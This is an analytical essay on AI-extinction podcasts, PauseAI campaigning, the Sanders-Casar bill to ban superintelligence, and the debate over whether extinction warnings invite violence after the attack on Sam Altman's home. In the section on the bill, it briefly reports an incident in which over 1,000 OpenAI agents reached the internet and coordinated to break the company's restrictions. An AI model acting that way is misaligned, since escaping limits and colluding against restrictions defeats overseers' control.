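At the LessOnline event in June 2026, Shapira debated people who already knew his argument well. The conference draws readers of LessWrong and similar blogs, many of whom call themselves rationalists and try to reason with explicit probabilities. He copied the format from Jubilee's *Surrounded*, in which one person sits in the middle of a circle and debates a series of opponents. He defended three claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned systems would lead to disaster. Everyone in the audience had a flag, and the producer called the next challenger once half of them had raised theirs.

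In the LessOnline session, nine people took ten turns, with one person going twice. The turns lasted two to five minutes and averaged a little over three. This format favors people with a single objection that listeners can grasp at once. Pope would have struggled with it, because he and Shapira talked for 48 minutes, longer than the whole session, before Shapira said they were getting closer to the crux.

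The format also makes objections harder to avoid, because later challengers can return to one that a lone guest might have dropped. William argued that the first obedient superintelligence would stop its rivals. Ishan, who spoke next, asked how terrorists would get a superintelligence at all when even today's models need giant data centres. Marius followed late in the session and told Shapira that he hadn't dealt properly with William's argument. Shapira complained that his challengers weren't accepting his premise of many competing powers. Marius asked how many, and Shapira said at least five and possibly 5,000. Marius replied that someone making a three-step case for doom has to justify his assumptions. Shapira then fell back on his second claim, which he thought was powerful enough on its own.

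The flags couldn't show who was winning, because a raised flag might mean that the challenger was weak, that the exchange had become repetitive or, as Shapira told the audience, that people disliked where his own answer was going. Nobody asked the audience for a P(doom) before or after the session, though Shapira had joked at the start that it would establish whether humanity was doomed.

### What the Munk vote measured

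At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, which Sherman later covered on *For Humanity*, the audience voted before and after on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. About two-thirds agreed beforehand. Support for the side Sherman calls "Team Save Us" then fell by about three percentage points, which made Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell the winners, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

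A vote like this gives the net change in a room, which is more than *Doom Debates* usually offers. But more people can switch sides than the net change shows. If 1,000 people voted and support fell from 67% to 64%, 30 supporters might have switched, or 130 supporters and 100 opponents might have. The side that starts with two-thirds of the room also has more supporters to lose and fewer opponents to win over. Ticket holders aren't typical of the public, and some may vote tactically to help their side.

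The question was also too broad to measure most of the changes of mind on Shapira's show. People who put the chance of extinction at 5% and at 95% can both agree that AI poses an existential threat. Robins could have gone from 3% to 8%, and Smith could have completely changed his mind about where the danger comes from, without either of them changing his vote. The result showed which side gained support that evening, but that doesn't make either side right.

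Shapira could get better evidence by asking his listeners for a number before an episode, right after it and again a few months later. The last answer matters most if Brodski is right that people change their minds slowly. About two-thirds of Robins's rise from 8% to 17% came in the year after the recording.

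## The shows' ties to PauseAI and other campaigns

PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants an international treaty to halt development of the most capable AI. It trains its members at gatherings called PauseCons. It held one in Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026, and Sherman went there to record an episode of *For Humanity*, which he released on 15 March. He told the activists that nothing was working fast enough or on a large enough scale.

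### Three days in Brussels

PauseAI (2026) offered the volunteers workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organising, and a keynote by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. On the Monday there was a conference inside the European Parliament and then a demonstration in the square outside, around a large black box that stood for systems nobody can see into. PauseAI had three demands for the European Union:

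1. Start negotiations for a global treaty to pause frontier AI, meaning systems more capable than today's best, until safety and alignment research makes "demonstrable progress".
2. Set up international oversight before anyone builds larger systems, including monitoring of computing power, compulsory safety evaluations and limits that governments can enforce.
3. Make sure that a handful of companies and governments don't take these decisions for everyone.

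PauseAI doesn't specify in its call for the demonstration how much progress would be enough or who would judge it. A company could claim that researchers have already made demonstrable progress, while someone who shares Shapira's view of the danger might never be satisfied.

In PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the Czech member Ondřej Kolář thanks Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's head, for "sharing the worries I have", and Saskia Bricmont sees political momentum towards a moratorium. Fournes told the parliamentarians that Europe already has leverage, because the most advanced AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. But PauseAI's own account of the meeting doesn't mention any member promising to propose a treaty.

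### Extinction first, or electricity bills first

The AI Risk Network's *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026) centred on a live debate between Sherman and Max Winga of ControlAI, another group that campaigns on extinction risk. The speaker list for PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) gives Winga's job as "creator outreach", so he works with people who make videos and podcasts. He and Sherman debated whether campaigners should talk about extinction directly or begin with the harms that people already face. The network's notes don't record which side each man took, but other people on the two shows have argued both.

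Three weeks before the gathering, Shapira told the trainee video makers to state openly that the chance of doom is "insanely high", arguing that somebody has to make it acceptable to say so. There is also a practical argument for being direct. A person who joins a campaign over her electricity bill hasn't agreed to support a treaty on superintelligence, and may leave once the bill goes down. The meeting in the Parliament also suggests that some politicians will listen to a direct warning.

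The journalist Jacob Ward told Sherman in December 2025 that talking only about extinction alienates the public. Inken, one of Shapira's trainees, had also noticed that people who hear they will die within two years keep scrolling or get angry. Philip Trippenbach, who works on public campaigns at the Seismic Foundation, presented search data on *For Humanity* two weeks after the Brussels episode. According to the AI Risk Network, he had found on Google Trends that searches about AI and extinction trailed searches about AI and jobs, children and suicide. He thought "this isn't fair" might be a stronger message than "we're all going to die".

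Votes are better evidence of what would make people volunteer than search data, which only show what people look up. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 midterm elections and passed about 33 that restrict data centres. The voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The result is strong for anyone who wants to slow construction, but Landes cautions against reading it as support for a ban on powerful models. Campaigners who start with local harms will still have to make the argument about extinction later, to supporters who joined for other reasons.

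### The missing volunteers

In its notes to the Brussels episode, the AI Risk Network complains that "despite 80% public support, almost nobody is actually showing up". It cites no poll for the 80% and doesn't say which country the figure covers or what people were asked. The wording of the question matters. *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports three other figures that Senator Bernie Sanders gave for Americans in an October column in *The Atlantic*: 91% think AI needs safeguards, 74% distrust the heads of AI companies and 73% fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Someone could hold all three views and still want companies to keep building more powerful AI, with better testing. Unless the question is known, the 80% isn't evidence of support for PauseAI's treaty.

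The complaint about turnout is fair. About 100 people demonstrated in Brussels. PauseAI expected just over 100 the following Saturday at what it called its largest protest yet in London, and the event page for PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* (2026) gives attendance at the training as 107. If 80% of Britain's roughly 55 million adults agreed with the movement, a march of 100 would attract about one supporter in 440,000.

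Part of the explanation is that joining a march in Brussels takes a Saturday and a train fare, far more than agreeing with a pollster does. One more marcher hardly changes the chance of a treaty, and people who stay at home would benefit from the treaty just as much. Every mass movement has this problem. Trippenbach proposes making the issue matter more to people who already agree, since most of them have other worries.

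Sherman's own requests don't help much. For example, in the notes to the episode about why nobody shows up, the network asks readers to subscribe.

### What the hosts ask of listeners

Sherman used to ask listeners of *For Humanity* to press for limits on AI, but by 2026 the usual request was to subscribe. In September 2025 he interviewed Michael and Dennis, who were on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters to demand a pause. In the episode notes, he urged listeners to "demand AI safety laws" and linked to a page on the website of the Center for AI Safety, where he had briefly worked that year. He also linked to the same page as an "AI Pause Petition". These demands differ because a safety law can let development continue, so a listener might want one but not the other. A month later he interviewed Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a state law on safety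 plans for the most advanced AI.

Shapira also asks little of his audience. When one of the trainees asked what they should do, Shapira (2026) answered, in *Why I Started Doom Debates*, that his show is "the top of the funnel", a marketing term for where people first hear of something. He suggested writing to a member of Congress, joining a protest, talking to friends and making AI a voting issue. But he spends little time on the show promoting any action, because he doesn't know of one that does far more good than the others. He thought sharing *Doom Debates* might be among the most efficient actions. If the show became popular enough, he said, politicians would conclude that it represents the public and make policy accordingly.

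His uncertainty is reasonable, but his plan skips a step. Politicians respond to voters in their own districts, and a senator can learn little about how those people will vote from a large audience spread over several countries. The funnel also has to send viewers somewhere. Shapira could send them to PauseAI, since he told the trainees that policy is the biggest lever available and mentioned PauseAI's treaty when he said it. But his notes to that talk link to the trainees' programme and to his own newsletter, channel and donation page, not to PauseAI.

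Sherman has a different reason for not promoting the treaty. He shares Peter Sparber's doubts about laws and treaties, and he said so in Brussels to volunteers whose first demand is a treaty. Although Sherman spent the weekend with PauseAI's members and Shapira did not, Sherman's views are further from the group's programme.

### Who knows whom

Shapira was involved with PauseAI before he started *Doom Debates*. He joined the movement, went to its protests and led chants through a megaphone, such as "pause AI because we don't want to die". His producer, Ori, is the only other full-time member of the team and previously spent a year doing communications work for ControlAI, after a career in public relations and advertising. Ori puts the chance of doom at about 75%, higher than Shapira does. Ori's former job doesn't mean that ControlAI has any say in the show. Viewers who give $1,000 or more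 may have some influence, because Shapira lets them into a private Discord group where they see episodes early and discuss strategy.

Sherman travelled to Brussels with Louis Berman and the filmmaker Beau Kershaw. The AI Risk Network describes Berman as a board member but doesn't name the board. His Manifund profile, *Louis S. Berman*, describes him as a PauseAI volunteer who leads a project to help people lobby the American government.

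Some people also appear both at the events and on the shows. Russell gave the Brussels keynote four months after telling Sherman that the head of a major AI company saw a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best hope for a good future. Fournes was on *For Humanity* three weeks before he spoke in the Parliament. David Krueger, who has been a guest of Sherman's, and the YouTuber Rob Miles, who has been a guest of Shapira's, both spoke at PauseCon London in 2025. Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a small field, but hosts, guests and activists may start to treat agreement among themselves as evidence that they are right.

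### The calls for a slower pace and the Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026 the argument spread from podcasts and small protests to Congress. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that this put all three at odds with President Trump, who was resisting more government oversight.

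Amodei wants companies to go more carefully towards much more powerful AI. OpenAI wants to raise the limit on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. PauseAI also ties further progress to safety research, but it would stop first and let governments decide when to restart. Sanders answered the executives when he introduced the bill on 23 September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, he said that someone racing towards a cliff hits the brakes and doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal".

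The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which would apply the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

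| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's treaty | Development of AI beyond today's most capable systems | Until safety research makes "demonstrable progress" | Worldwide |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training, modifying or releasing AI above the computing threshold | Until the new department is ready | United States |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Building or releasing superintelligence | Permanently | United States, which would also seek agreements abroad |

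The bill is weaker than PauseAI's proposal on ordinary frontier AI. A department could hire its staff and write its rules in a couple of years, and companies could then resume with its approval even if nobody had learned how to control a superintelligence. The bill is stricter on superintelligence itself, because only Congress could lift the ban, regardless of progress in safety research.

Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that some existing models qualify. According to The Standard, the House version requires that the AI surpass people in most fields or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. That is closer to what Shapira and Sherman mean,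 though less demanding than their "practically every task".

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill in terms that would fit either podcast. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course. But Sanders built his case on recent events. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, he and Casar describe an incident, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. They also quote the agents' messages to one another. Noah Smith had told Shapira in March that politicians don't take drastic action against something that has never happened. Shapira hoped a popular show would persuade them, but the bill fits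 Smith's view better.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and was still in committee in November. Landes reports that the Democrats then won both chambers, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers in the House, asked her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to introduce his again in January 2027. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

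An American ban would also leave other countries free to continue, which PauseAI's treaty is meant to prevent. But the treaty would achieve little without the United States, and Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in February that his government totally rejects global governance of AI. Fournes told the European Parliament that Europe should have a framework ready for when the American administration changes. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee's account, describes volunteers at another PauseCon that year lobbying for a treaty between the United States and China in particular. They also asked politicians to speak publicly about extinction and to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a smaller request that doesn't depend on China.

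Some critics distrust the whole campaign. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) mentions the view that doomerism is another form of hype for the AI industry. Talk of godlike machines can make a company's products sound impressive, but it is less clear how the industry would gain from a bill that would outlaw its most ambitious product and could send its managers to prison.

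### Can an activist host a fair debate?

Sherman's ties do little to undermine what he claims to offer, since he has never promised a neutral forum and was willing to tell PauseAI's volunteers that their main demand wasn't enough. The drawback is that his listeners hear campaigners argue about tactics, as in Brussels, more often than they hear anyone dispute the goal.

Shapira wants powerful people to feel that they must defend their views on his show, and he has also led chants against the work they do. In his defense, he is open about his activism. Listeners who know that he belongs to PauseAI can take that into account, whereas an interviewer who shared his sympathies but wasn't a member might influence them more. His guests have interests too, and a chief executive has far more money at stake than a volunteer activist.

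Openness helps only the viewers who hear about it, however, and someone who comes across a single episode may learn that Shapira's P(doom) is 50% without learning that he belongs to PauseAI and has campaigned for a pause. That viewer would know what he believes about the risk, but not which policy he wants or which friends he would disappoint if he changed his mind. Lumpenspace had this in mind when he called Shapira "socially stuck". The charge is unfair as an argument about AI, because Shapira could be stuck and still be right, but it is a good reason for someone else to run the debate.

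There is little sign that PauseAI's programme determines what Shapira says on air. In his debate with Ben Goertzel, for example, he passed up a chance to argue for a treaty. His affiliation matters more when he invites guests, because an executive has to consider that the host, who also edits the show, has protested against the industry. Shapira could remove much of this excuse for declining by letting an outsider moderate and giving the guest an unedited copy.

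## The dispute over whether extinction warnings invite violence

In May 2025 CAIS hired John Sherman as director of public engagement and national spokesperson. CAIS said his work would include emotional video advertising, partnerships with online influencers and local campaigns. "It's time to get loud," Sherman said in the announcement. CAIS dismissed him within weeks, reportedly for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how great the danger was.

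### A prediction or an encouragement

Liron Shapira made the reason public in a post on X. CAIS also posted about the dismissal, but its wording was ambiguous. One reader thought it meant either that CAIS had given in to public pressure, or that it hadn't known Sherman would say such things and considered them grounds for dismissal. CAIS doesn't appear to have explained further. The remark is therefore the likely reason, but CAIS hasn't clearly confirmed it.

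The dispute followed a compilation of clips from Sherman's podcast, and many people argued from conflicting paraphrases of a remark he made. His defenders repeated it as a claim about what people *would* do, while one critic described him as saying that people *should* burn down AI labs and that the employees should go to jail for attempted murder. The paraphrases don't show when Sherman made the remark or what he had been discussing.

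Sherman's defenders thought CAIS had punished him for a prediction. Someone who warns that a famine will cause riots isn't asking anyone to riot. They also argued that CAIS made his critics look right by giving in, and that it shouldn't have hired him if it couldn't accept what he said on his show. The last complaint is fair, because he had been publishing episodes for about eighteen months.

His critics answered that a public speaker's audience includes people who are unwell or already inclined to violence. One critic pointed to as many as six deaths, which the critic linked partly to ideas from the rationalist and AI alignment communities. On this view, a spokesman has to consider how the most extreme listener might act on a statement, even if it is legal and most people understand it correctly.

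The defence that Sherman was only making a prediction overlooks the condition he reportedly included, that people would attack labs if they *understood*. The famine forecaster, by contrast, blames riots on hunger. "If you knew what was in that sausage, you wouldn't eat it" is also a prediction, but people usually hear it as advice. A listener could likewise take Sherman's remark to mean that a well-informed person would attack a lab. He may not have intended this, and he wasn't telling anyone to attack one.

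The prediction that understanding the risk would make people violent was also poor. By that reasoning, those who have thought about the risk longest should have been the first to act. But Sherman thinks doom is likely and hasn't attacked a lab, and Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of it, writes papers. PauseAI's supporters went to Brussels and held workshops and a demonstration.

CAIS therefore had a reasonable case for choosing a different spokesman. A spokesman has to expect that people will quote an awkward sentence without the hour of explanation a podcast host could add. Still, CAIS had itself published Sherman's statement that extinction means a listener's family "slaughtered", so it was willing to frighten people. A year later the Center for AI Safety (2026) gave a similar post to Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the trading company Robinhood, and said she would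 turn safety research into narratives for a wider audience.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. He has pleaded not guilty.

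The San Francisco District Attorney alleges in *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) that the defendant travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, and attacked at 3:30 in the morning, when his target would be asleep. He is charged with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life, and federal prosecutors have added charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm.

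Prosecutors base their account of his motive largely on a document they say he was carrying. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that his writings describe AI as a danger to humanity and warn of "impending extinction". He allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he "must lead by example". The document also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to other AI executives and investors.

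Diamond Ward, the public defender for the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home, called the case "a property crime at best", Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports. She later said that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), and that a mental health crisis explained his actions.

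Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing in May at which the two sides argued about this. Ward said Moreno-Gama had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had sought treatment for problems including psychosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, said he had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Kenneth Wine said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

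Both accounts could be partly true. A person with psychosis can plan for weeks, and a fear that many healthy people share can become part of a delusion. If that happened here, neither extinction warnings nor his illness alone would explain what he did.

Police have also considered whether Moreno-Gama had help. They were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial. Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers weren't pursuing that option at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI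 CEO's SF home* (2026).

His known link to any campaign is weak. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack.

None of these accounts connects him with *For Humanity*, *Doom Debates* or any other podcast. The phrase "impending extinction" would fit either show, but it would also fit Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, a bestselling book and years of newspaper coverage. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* notes that nobody knew what events or content had led him from online discussion to violence. A trial might reveal what he read and watched. Until then, the attack is evidence that someone who fears AI may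 turn violent, but not that either host contributed to it.

The attack makes the critics' general worry harder to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that CAIS was right about Sherman. It came eleven months after CAIS hired him, and nobody has shown that the suspect had heard of him.

### Balik, Alioto and the airstrike

Shapira took up the question on *Doom Debates* after the attack, in episodes with Steven Balik and John Alioto. He had to answer the charge that talk of extinction leads to violence, whatever the speaker intends. According to this argument, if enough people are told that a few companies are about to kill their children, somebody will try to stop those companies by force. The debates also covered a passage from Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which critics often cite as proof that the message itself is violent.

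Yudkowsky had proposed a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would track sales of the specialised chips. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of them, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training.

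Yudkowsky was therefore willing to see a data centre bombed, but he was writing about what governments should do to enforce a treaty, not inviting readers to do it themselves. Shapira's reply to his critics relies on this distinction. Governments ultimately back almost every law with force, and someone who wants the police to arrest burglars isn't calling for vigilantes.

The distinction between state enforcement and private violence is sound. A government can announce a rule in advance, so people can avoid the penalty by obeying, and courts and voters can restrain the government, at least in a democracy. A man who throws a petrol bomb gives his targets no warning, hearing or appeal. Yudkowsky's treaty would, if anything, remove a motive for private attacks, because people who trust the authorities to deal with a danger have less reason to act on it themselves.

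However, the comparison with police doesn't fit Yudkowsky's example, which was a country outside the agreement that had never accepted the rule. Bombing it would be closer to war than to law enforcement. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future danger, the United Nations Security Council condemned the attack. Yudkowsky's plan might still be right if a rogue data centre really could kill everyone, but its defenders would have to argue for it on those grounds, because calling the airstrike "enforcement" doesn't make it lawful.

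Shapira's reply also doesn't fully answer the charge about effects. It shows that he and Yudkowsky don't endorse private violence, but a listener could still hear that stopping data centres is worth a war, see governments doing nothing and decide to act alone. To answer the charge, Shapira would have to address whether such a listener would be reasoning correctly and how much of the blame would belong to the person who warned him.

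### Does a high P(doom) justify violence?

The argument for violence is that if AI will probably kill eight billion people, then killing one executive to prevent it seems justified. Some critics think doomers must either accept this argument or admit they don't believe what they say.

It is a mistake to confuse the size of a danger with the effect of an act. Suppose an attack lowers the chance of doom by d, because it delays a company, and raises it by b, because of the backlash. If the future is worth V and the attack does direct harm H, its expected value is (d − b) × V − H. P(doom) matters here only as a limit on d, since an attack can't remove more risk than exists. Someone who puts doom at 80% has no more reason to think that a firebomb would help than someone who puts it at 8%. If b is larger than d, a higher V makes the attack worse.

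In practice, d would be tiny. OpenAI could replace a chief executive in days. If the leading companies' lead is as short as William claimed at LessOnline, even destroying a whole lab might delay the most advanced AI by only about a month. The harm could last much longer, because a treaty needs politicians' support and politicians avoid movements that people associate with firebombs. Noah Smith's contacts in Washington were already wary of Yudkowsky's supporters.

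The weakness of this reply is that it depends on facts, and someone could get them wrong by believing he had found the one target that mattered. Suppose that 10,000 people accept the danger, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help and being ready to carry it out. About ten of them would be dangerous. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision tends to fall to whoever most overestimates the benefits.

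There is good reason for a rule against private violence that makes no exception for people who judge it justified. Opponents of abortion, meat and fossil fuels also sincerely believe they are witnessing killing on a huge scale. A rule that let people attack anyone they were sure was causing mass death would allow all of them to use violence, and most would have to be wrong about someone they attacked.

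A determined critic could appeal to self-defence instead. Most people think it is right to use force against someone who is about to murder your family, and Sherman has described the danger in almost those terms. But the law and common morality normally require that the threat is immediate, that nothing milder would work, and that the force would stop the threat. Sherman expects disaster in two to five years, people can still vote, sue, protest and lobby, and burning a gate in Russian Hill does not stop the threat he describes.

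These conditions would weaken if disaster were hours away and one person could certainly prevent it by breaking into a building. Most moral theories would then allow the break-in, and probably worse acts. A doomer can admit this without embarrassment, because a sceptic would have to say the same if someone were about to launch a nuclear missile. Nobody listening to these podcasts is in that position, and a listener who feels sure he is should first doubt his own judgment.

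### Is a speaker responsible for what listeners do?

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is aimed at producing immediate lawless action and is likely to produce it. Neither Sherman's reported remark nor Yudkowsky's article comes anywhere near that standard, though lawful speech can still be irresponsible.

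People who issue a warning aren't guilty just because they foresaw that somebody might misuse it. With a large enough audience, almost any alarming statement may reach someone who reacts violently. Doctors with good evidence of a vaccine's side effects should publish it, even though they know a few people may threaten the vaccine's makers. If Shapira is even roughly right about the odds of extinction, failing to warn people would be far worse than the small risk that one of them does something terrible.

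If the warnings themselves were to blame for violence, some AI executives would share that blame, because Altman and the heads of two rival companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. After the attack on his home, Altman wrote in a blog post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but he objected to how people expressed it and asked them to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

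Speakers are responsible for the parts of a message that add risk without adding information. A listener can learn that AI may kill everyone, why it might, and what governments could do about it without hearing LeCun and Mitchell called "Team Kill Us". Such names, and Sherman's promise of villains, make his show more open to this criticism than Shapira's, because Shapira mostly attacks arguments. Both sides are at fault, as Ben Goertzel's line about killing his grandma shows.

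Some people would object that softer language fails to convey an emergency. A host who believes that disaster is likely shouldn't have to sound calm, but they can warn urgently about the danger without expressing hatred of particular people.

Hosts also have a duty to speak against violence, before an attack as well as after one. Shapira condemned the firebombing when he talked to lumpenspace a few weeks later. The listeners a host most needs to reach already accept his P(doom), so they may take a statement that violence has "no place" in the conversation as mere politeness. The argument that an attack would make disaster more likely addresses what they care about, but a host who makes only that argument is telling them just that violence is a bad strategy. Listeners who think they have found a violent plan that would work also need to hear that they have no right to kill people for it.

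## Who watches, who pays and what the viewing is worth

Sherman and Shapira measure their audiences in different ways. In May 2025, CAIS credited *For Humanity* with more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers after eighteen months. Shapira, who prefers watch time, reports over 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month in Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, a fundraising appeal he updated in September 2026. These figures can't show which podcast has the larger audience, because a subscriber count includes anyone who clicked a button once, perhaps years ago, while watch time measures the hours people spend viewing.

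Sherman's other figures come from an appeal and a job advertisement. In the appeal, Dads Against AGI, a company he and Louis Berman set up to fund *For Humanity* and other media projects, claimed "over 100,000" subscribers in one paragraph and "more than 50,000" in another, probably because somebody had updated only part of the text. In the advertisement, *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, the AI Risk Network promised in mid-2025 that the hosts of a new show for parents would have more than 200,000 subscribers from their first episode, because the network was about to take over *For Humanity*'s channel. Several shows have since shared those subscribers, so the total no longer measures *For Humanity* alone. *Artificial Insanity*, a younger show by two Hollywood producers, had nearly 30,000 followers across its accounts when Shapira interviewed them in late 2026.

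| Date | Show | Claimed audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | *Doom Debates* | 640 subscribers, 5,800 hours watched in two months | Doom Debates |
| Probably early 2025 | *For Humanity* | "More than 50,000" and "over 100,000" subscribers | Dads Against AGI |
| May 2025 | *For Humanity* | Over 150,000 subscribers | CAIS |
| Mid-2025 | *For Humanity*'s channel | More than 200,000 subscribers | AI Risk Network |
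| Around late 2025 | *Doom Debates* | 40,000 views a month | Doom Debates |
| February 2026 | *Doom Debates* | "150K" subscribers (doubtful), about 2,000 hours watched per video | Shapira |
| September 2026 | *Doom Debates* | Over 20,000 hours watched and 10,000 downloads a month | Doom Debates |
| Late 2026 | *Artificial Insanity* | Nearly 30,000 followers on all accounts | Shapira |

### Subscribers without viewers

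The figure of 150K subscribers in the transcript of Shapira's February 2026 talk is probably a mistake. In August 2024 he had 640 subscribers, and his recent episodes averaged 1,400 views of about thirteen and a half minutes each. If people still watched for that long in February 2026, 2,000 hours a video would mean about 8,900 views, roughly six times as many. Subscribers would have grown more than 230 times over the same period to reach 150,000. A total of 15,000 is more plausible, and one extra zero in the transcript would explain the difference, though only YouTube's own count from that month could confirm it.

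Shapira's advertising income doesn't settle the question, because YouTube pays channels for the adverts people see, not for subscribers. He was earning about $400 a month. With 40,000 views a month, that comes to $10 per thousand views, which is plausible for long videos.

Some of Sherman's subscribers may not watch his hour-long interviews about extinction, because they subscribed after seeing very brief videos that were mainly about other subjects. He made YouTube Shorts about life tips, memes or surprising facts and ended them with a warning about AGI. Dads Against AGI called this "stealth-style messaging" and said that some Shorts turned 20–30% of their viewers into subscribers. By comparison, *Doom Debates* gained one subscriber for every forty views in its first two months.

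Paid promotion can widen the gap. Dads Against AGI said that every dollar it raised would go on Google and YouTube adverts, and that it wanted to "scale" its tests of them, so it had presumably bought some already. In the comments on a later appeal, the AI Risk Network's *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before its too late*, a reader called GV noticed that many of the network's videos had a lot of views but very few likes. Most channels GV followed had about twenty times as many likes for the same number of views, and GV asked whether the network had bought its views. Lindsay Langenhoven, who writes for the network, answered that likes were optional and that the team had recently put reach first. She didn't say whether it had bought views, although she had told another reader that donations would help pay for advertising. Buying adverts is different from paying for fake viewers, but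 people who see a video through an advert are less likely to like it or keep watching.

Shapira has paid for promotion too. He sponsored LessOnline and Manifest, conferences where he has also performed. *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* lists YouTube adverts among the things donations of $1,000 or more can help pay for, but doesn't give the amount he has spent on them.

### Who is watching

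In February 2026, 96% of *Doom Debates* viewers were male, and 80% of its subscribers lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Shapira was unhappy that so few women watched. He said the communities his show grew out of, including LessWrong, had always been mostly male, and he expected more women to watch as he attracted more famous guests, such as Yann LeCun. However, a guest like LeCun might just attract more men.

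Shapira was speaking to the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme that gives video makers mentors, production help and money to explain AI safety to the public. Its founder, Akshai Singh, had chosen people with very different audiences. Lauren reviews books for viewers who dislike anything to do with AI, and had been "drip-feeding" them the subject. Janet, a former lawyer, had made 247 short videos in 233 days, mostly about how AI will change work, and wanted to lead her viewers from practical advice to the larger danger. Gaetan makes videos in French, and Inken wanted to reach Germans. These creators could reach people who would never start a two-hour debate, though a different presenter doesn't guarantee a different audience. Veronica, who used to build autonomous ships for the American military, said the viewers of her latest video were all men.

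The hosts of *Artificial Insanity*, Jess and Sophie, met at Mindshow, a company that used virtual reality to make animation faster and has since closed. They started the podcast around late 2025 because they couldn't find one that explained AI to people who know nothing about technology. Sophie blames "AI panic" for their layoffs. She says studios stopped approving shows that they would have to make with the old methods, though she doesn't think AI had already taken over their work.

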